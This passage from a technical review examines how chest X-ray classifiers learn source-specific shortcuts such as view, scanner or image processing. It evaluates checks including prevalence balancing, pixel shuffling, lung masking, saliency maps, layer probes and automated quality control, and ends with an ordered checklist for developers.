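Weighting did worst of all the methods in the CheXpert experiment. This is hard to explain, because at the reported pneumonia rates the weights would range only from about 0.6 to 1.1, and such small changes should hardly affect training. The results also varied widely between the three runs, so the experiment is weak evidence against weighting in general.

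A second experiment in the same study shows more clearly what balancing does. The researchers built four training sets from CheXpert that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the AP and PA views. Each set had 10,000 images from each view and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. The researchers trained a classifier in the standard way on each set, tested it on MIMIC-CXR, and measured how well an adversary could predict the view from the classifier's pneumonia score.

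| Ratio of pneumonia rates between views | External AUROC for pneumonia | AUROC for view, from the pneumonia score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.496 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.624 | 0.756 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.585 | 0.918 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.575 | 0.944 |

When pneumonia was equally common in both views, the classifier's pneumonia score did not predict the view, although a network trained to identify the view from the image did so without error. When pneumonia was twice as common in one view, the score predicted the view far better than the diagnosis itself could. Because pneumonia was uncommon in both views, a perfect classifier's output would have predicted the view with an AUROC of only 0.52. The score's higher AUROC is strong evidence that the classifier used the view, and external performance fell as this dependence grew.

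Balancing cannot remove covariate shift, since the new hospital's images still look different. It also leaves more complicated relations between source and disease. For example, two hospitals may have the same overall rate of pneumonia, but most cases may be in older patients at one and younger patients at the other. A network that recognises both age and hospital could still use this difference to predict pneumonia. Balancing the sources for pneumonia may also leave them unbalanced for pneumothorax, because prevalence differs by disease.

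### Exporting all images in the same way

Matched export would convert each hospital's DICOM files using the same rules for intensity, bit depth, size and compression, instead of correcting finished JPEGs and PNGs. This would avoid some irreversible damage, such as detail lost through clipping or reduction to 256 grey levels. Both the Boston and Stanford collections are now available as DICOM files. Training the same classifiers on the released JPEGs and on newly exported versions, with the same patients and labels, would measure how much the original export contributed to the drop in performance between these hospitals. None of the six studies made this comparison.

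Exporting all images in exactly the same way cannot remove every source difference, because the X-ray machine has already processed each image before it reaches the archive. Applying the same software to the files cannot undo this processing unless the hospital has kept the detector's original readings. In the mammography study by Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, a simple classifier still identified the source almost perfectly after all the images had been converted in the same way.

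## Checking a classifier for shortcuts before using it elsewhere

Since no remedy removes every source difference, developers need to check how much a finished classifier depends on them. An external test is the obvious way, but many developers have no labelled images from a second hospital. A classifier can also pass the test by using a shortcut that works at both hospitals, as DeGrave and colleagues warn. Researchers have therefore tried checks that examine the classifier or its training images more directly.

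### Estimating external accuracy from shuffled images

In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) estimate a classifier's external accuracy using only internal data. They move every pixel in an image to a random position, which destroys the signs of disease. The result looks like grey noise but has the same histogram as the original, so differences in overall brightness and contrast remain.

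The method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the normal images and measure its internal AUROC.
2. Reset the network, train it on shuffled images and measure its AUROC on shuffled test images. Each image gets a new random order every time the network sees it.
3. Subtract whatever the shuffled score gains over chance:

estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − (shuffled AUROC − 0.5)

For example, a DenseNet-121 trained to detect five findings in MIMIC-CXR had an average internal AUROC of 0.85. When trained on shuffled images instead, it still reached 0.63, which is 0.13 above chance. Subtracting 0.13 from 0.85 gives an estimate of 0.72 (the paper reports 0.73, presumably from unrounded scores). The network's actual AUROC on CheXpert was 0.73.

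The table shows the other chest X-ray results and one for electrocardiograms (ECGs).

| Training data | External test | Internal | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
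| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 images | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| German ECGs | Russian ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Across all 13 datasets, which also included CT scans, lung sounds and discharge summaries, the internal score was too high by 0.20 on average and the estimate was too low by 0.04. Some of the estimate's errors cancel out in that average, but its mean absolute error is still only about 0.05, far better than assuming that performance will not fall.

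The estimate worked best where a large loss was likely. It correctly predicted that the COVID-19 classifier's score would drop severely and that, among the other X-ray classifiers, the one trained on MIMIC-CXR and NIH images would score lowest. About 17% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 2.5% of the NIH images are labelled as cardiomegaly, so recognising which dataset an image came from would have helped that network on its internal test. For the networks trained on CheXpert alone, however, the internal score was closer than the estimate to the external result.

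The method assumes that anything a network can learn from a histogram will fail at another hospital. But disease also changes the histogram, as when a large effusion turns part of a dark lung pale. Ong Ly and colleagues checked the assumption by testing the networks trained on shuffled images with shuffled images from other hospitals. The average AUROC was only 0.52, and they concluded that little of what the networks had learned carries over. However, a real sign of disease could also fail this test if the other hospital processed its images differently.

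Subtraction also assumes that the normal network uses the histogram as much as the shuffled one does. These invented cases show how the estimate can miss in either direction:

| Cue the normal network uses | Internal | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung signs only, although the histogram also predicts disease | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Sharpness only, which shuffling destroys | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

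The second case matters most for processing fingerprints. Blur, noise and compression mainly affect how neighbouring pixels relate, so shuffling the pixels removes most traces of them. In Dack and Dai's experiments, a network was far worse at identifying the source dataset from shuffled pixels than from shuffled patches. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses structural cues and that the estimate is not a strict lower limit.

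A shuffled score near 0.5 therefore means only that the network could not predict the disease from grey levels alone. A high score means that grey levels do predict the label, which is a good reason to look for differences in machines or settings, but it does not prove that the normal network uses grey levels. The estimate is also the same for every outside hospital, regardless of its images.

### Hiding the lungs

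Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that developers could remove disease signs by a method other than shuffling, such as masking the lungs. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested masking on 93,203 PadChest images and five findings. They made four altered versions of each image. Two hid the lungs and two kept only the lungs, using either the lungs' outline or a rectangle around both lungs. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each version and another on the full images, then tested all five networks on every version.

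Networks trained and tested with the rectangle covering the lungs still had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the areas around the lungs contained useful information beyond what this model could get from those three facts. That information could come from tubes, body build, text or image processing.

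A more direct test of what a normal network uses is to take the one trained on full images and hide the lungs only when testing it. The study's preprint, *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024), reports these AUROCs for effusion:

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lungs hidden along their outline | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs visible, cut along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs visible | 0.91 |

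The network did better on images with the lungs masked out than on images showing only the lungs, and the other four findings showed the same pattern. This suggests a shortcut, but the evidence is weaker for effusion and cardiomegaly. In effusion, fluid collects around the lung, so a mask that follows the lung's outline can leave the fluid visible, as Sourget and colleagues note. The heart also remains visible, so the network could still detect cardiomegaly without a shortcut.

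The network may also have scored 0.47 partly because an image with everything but the lungs blacked out looks very different from anything it saw in training. Keeping only the lungs changed the network's internal features more than removing the lungs did. Their average similarity to the features of the full image was 0.76 with only the lungs kept, compared with 0.90 with the lungs removed.

To check whether the masked images still contained visible signs of disease, the researchers showed a radiology resident with five years of experience 75 test images, three for each combination of finding and version. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. In both, the mask followed the lungs' outline, and one was cardiomegaly with the heart still visible.

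This makes it less likely that the networks relied on signs a doctor would recognise. But the comparison is rough, because the resident had to name conditions while the networks only had to rank images. The paper does not report how often the resident raised false alarms on these images. The resident also found some of the full images hard to read without knowing the view.

Sourget and colleagues then tested the networks on full ChestX-ray14 images. Those trained on images with the lungs masked out had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63, and the one trained on full images had 0.56 to 0.72. The low scores are consistent with cues outside the lungs transferring poorly. However, the networks trained on masked images had not been trained on any full ones, and those trained only on lung outlines also did poorly, at 0.53 to 0.60.

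The same study shows that a network can pass a masking test and still use a shortcut. In photographs of the retina, networks detected glaucoma little better than chance once the optic disc was hidden, as they should. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc only in the glaucoma images, the AUROC of the network trained on discs rose to 1. The network had apparently learned to use disc size, which does not indicate glaucoma by itself.

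If a chest X-ray classifier performs at chance with the lungs hidden, that rules out a strong cue outside the lungs, but not traces of image processing within them. If it scores well with a rectangle over the lungs, the rest of the image predicts the diagnosis. A high score from a classifier trained on full images also shows that it can use this information. Further tests are needed to identify the cue and measure how much it contributes when the lungs are visible. Sourget and colleagues describe their method as a way to evaluate the risk of shortcut learning, not to prove its presence or absence.

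### Heatmaps as a warning of errors

Many developers check a classifier by looking at saliency maps, assuming that a map centred on the wrong place reveals a mistake. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this assumption. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH images, then tested them on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 from CheXpert and 3,000 from VinDr-CXR, a collection from two hospitals in Hanoi. Several radiologists had agreed on the labels for the CheXpert and VinDr-CXR images.

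The table gives the average AUROC, using the same findings for each internal and external pair.

| | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, eight findings | 0.857 | 0.844 |
| CheXpert, same eight findings | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| NIH, ten findings | 0.829 | 0.817 |
| VinDr-CXR, same ten findings | 0.893 | 0.886 |

Performance fell slightly at Stanford and rose in Hanoi, where the labels were cleaner. The thresholds transferred much less well. For oedema at Stanford, the DenseNet's sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUROC was still 0.83. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed this drop.

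For each heatmap, Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of its weight that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the weight, the ratio is 1.6. An evenly spread heatmap has a ratio of 1. They then measured how well this ratio and the classifier's confidence, meaning the distance between its score and the threshold, each separated correct positive findings from false alarms. The table gives the DenseNet's AUROCs.

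| | NIH | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Heatmap's concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding the heatmap to a confidence-based detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

Adding heatmaps to the error detector gave no useful improvement. When the researchers set up the detector on NIH images, they could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any of the three sites, and in Hanoi the heatmaps made the detector worse. At the NIH, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common among false alarms after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were more common among correct findings, so the detector applied the NIH pattern where the opposite was true. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to differences in which findings the network flagged at each hospital and how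 often each was wrong.

The mathematics of the DenseNet helps explain the result. Its last layer divides the image into a 10 by 10 grid and computes a value *M* for each cell. The score *z*, in log odds, is the average of these values plus a constant *b*:

*z* = *b* + (1/100) × Σ *M*(cell)

The Grad-CAM heatmap used here shows the positive values of *M*. It therefore shows how the score is spread over the image and is not a separate check on it. A confident false alarm must have high values somewhere, and these were usually in the chest, as they were for correct findings. The vision transformer has no such final layer, but the overall result was the same, including with two other kinds of heatmap.

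A heatmap centred on the chest is not evidence that a finding is correct, and it cannot rule out a shortcut based on contrast or sharpness. If a heatmap highlights a marker or a pacemaker, the developer can test whether the classifier relies on that object, for example by removing it from the image and measuring how the score changes. The study did not include doctors reading the heatmaps, so it cannot show whether they would notice something that is not reflected in a single number.

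Filtering by confidence worked modestly better. Keeping the more confident half of the positive findings lowered the share of false alarms by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network and hospital. For example, the DenseNet's share fell from 56.6% to 42.1% in Hanoi.

### Looking for shortcuts layer by layer

If different kinds of shortcut appear at different depths in a network, a developer might be able to identify them by examining its layers. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* tests this idea on a network already trained on X-rays and text. The researchers left the network unchanged and attached 17 linear classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. They trained each probe to detect disease, then plotted its average confidence, measured as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5.

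For pneumothorax on NIH images, confidence stayed low until the 13th of the network's 16 blocks, then rose sharply for patients with the disease. Among patients without it, confidence was higher for those with a chest drain. The researchers consider this consistent with a local shortcut, because earlier experiments had found that small added objects affect the later layers. But confidence also rose for patients who had the disease and no drain, as it would if the later layers were detecting the disease itself. The drain labels are also unreliable, since three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain despite being labelled as having none.

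For pneumothorax on PadChest images, confidence peaked at the third block. The researchers compared images from two manufacturers' machines and thought the early peak might indicate a diffuse shortcut, such as a machine's noise pattern. However, the peak appeared for both manufacturers, and only four of the diseased patients in the test set had been imaged on one manufacturer's machines. That manufacturer's images also contain an "R" marker, which is a local cue. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from the plots whether the shortcut is diffuse or local.

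The paper's AUROCs provide a simpler check. Philips machines produced 78 of the 82 test images with pneumothorax, but only about half of the images without it. The formula for a classifier that uses only the source gives an AUROC of 0.73 when the source is the manufacturer. The final probe scored 0.875 on all the images, but 0.801 on the Philips images and 0.852 on the others. If the probe had learned to use the manufacturer, we would expect its overall score to be higher than both separate scores, as it is here. This could also happen if patients imaged on Philips machines had more obvious disease, and all three scores are uncertain because there were so few cases.

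For cardiomegaly, which was about equally common on both manufacturers' machines, the curves showed no sign of a shortcut. This fits the rule that a source cue helps only when it correlates with the label, but a flat curve does not prove that a network is free of shortcuts. For now, a peak can at most suggest where to look for a shortcut, and developers need many diseased patients in every group before they can interpret one.

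### Checking the images before training

Developers can also look for likely shortcuts before training a classifier. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, free software that standardises X-rays and selects images for a radiologist to review. The team developed and tested it on 21,862 images, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries.

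AutoQC applies the display settings stored in each DICOM file, removes text and markers, crops unnecessary borders and checks for poor-quality images. Applying the display settings reduced the differences between manufacturers on three simple measures of brightness and contrast. AutoQC removed all text and markers from 88.5% of the test images and left some or all of them in 2.7%. A further 8.9% had none. It misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as an annotation in about one image in 200 and painted over part of the lungs.

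The quality check was less reliable, finding only 34.0% of the poor images while correctly accepting 96.7% of the good ones. Most of the images it missed had scratches or missing pixels, which were common in one of the test datasets. With those images excluded, it found all the remaining poor images, including those with blur, low contrast or excessive sharpening. These faults are the most relevant to the traces left by image processing, but a hospital's images can differ slightly in sharpness and still pass the check.

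Selby and colleagues also tested whether removing text from the training images changes what a network learns. They trained networks to identify the view, which is often written on the image. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the text was removed, so it had relied on the text. Networks trained on images without text did well on images with or without it. This shows that cleaning the training images can prevent this shortcut, though the task was to identify the view, not a disease.

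The researchers found that the information stored with the images was often incomplete or wrong. One header field meant to record the view did so in only 56.5% of the files, and 2.9% of those would have led a user to mistake a side view for a frontal one. A developer looking for correlations between view and disease therefore needs to check the images as well as the headers.

AutoQC shows the developer which images to repair, exclude or inspect. If it finds few problems, the images probably contain little text and few gross faults, but a classifier may still be able to recognise their source. Selby and colleagues did not train a source classifier on the cleaned images or measure whether cleaning improves disease detection at a new hospital.

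### An order for the checks

None of these studies tested whether classifiers that pass several checks do better at new hospitals than those that fail. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu, Sundar and colleagues, 2024) calls for standardised benchmarks and automated detection tools, which would make such comparisons easier. In the meantime, the results support taking the steps below in order. A step is marked "Untested" if the studies did not establish that it helps predict or improve performance at a new hospital.

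1. Count how common the disease is for each hospital, machine, view and department. Calculate the AUROC that these facts would give without the image, and balance the data or collect more if it is well above 0.5.
2. Remove text and markers, then inspect a sample of images from every source. (Untested)
3. Train a source classifier on the cleaned images, and use shortcut detectives to check whether contrast or sharpness differs between diseased and healthy patients. (Untested)
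4. Train the disease classifier and compare its overall AUROC with its AUROC within each hospital and machine type. A much higher overall score suggests that it uses the source.
5. Test it with the lungs hidden, and train a second network on shuffled images. Use the results to look for cues, not to certify the classifier. Where possible, change a suspected cue in otherwise identical images and measure the effect on the score.
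6. Test the classifier at two or more outside hospitals, using diseased and healthy patients from the same machines and labels confirmed by radiologists. Report sensitivity and specificity at the original thresholds as well as the AUROC.
7. Adjust the thresholds on labelled images from the hospital that will use the classifier, then test it on other patients there. (Untested)
8. Once it is in use, have doctors review the least confident positive findings first, and do not treat a plausible heatmap as confirmation.
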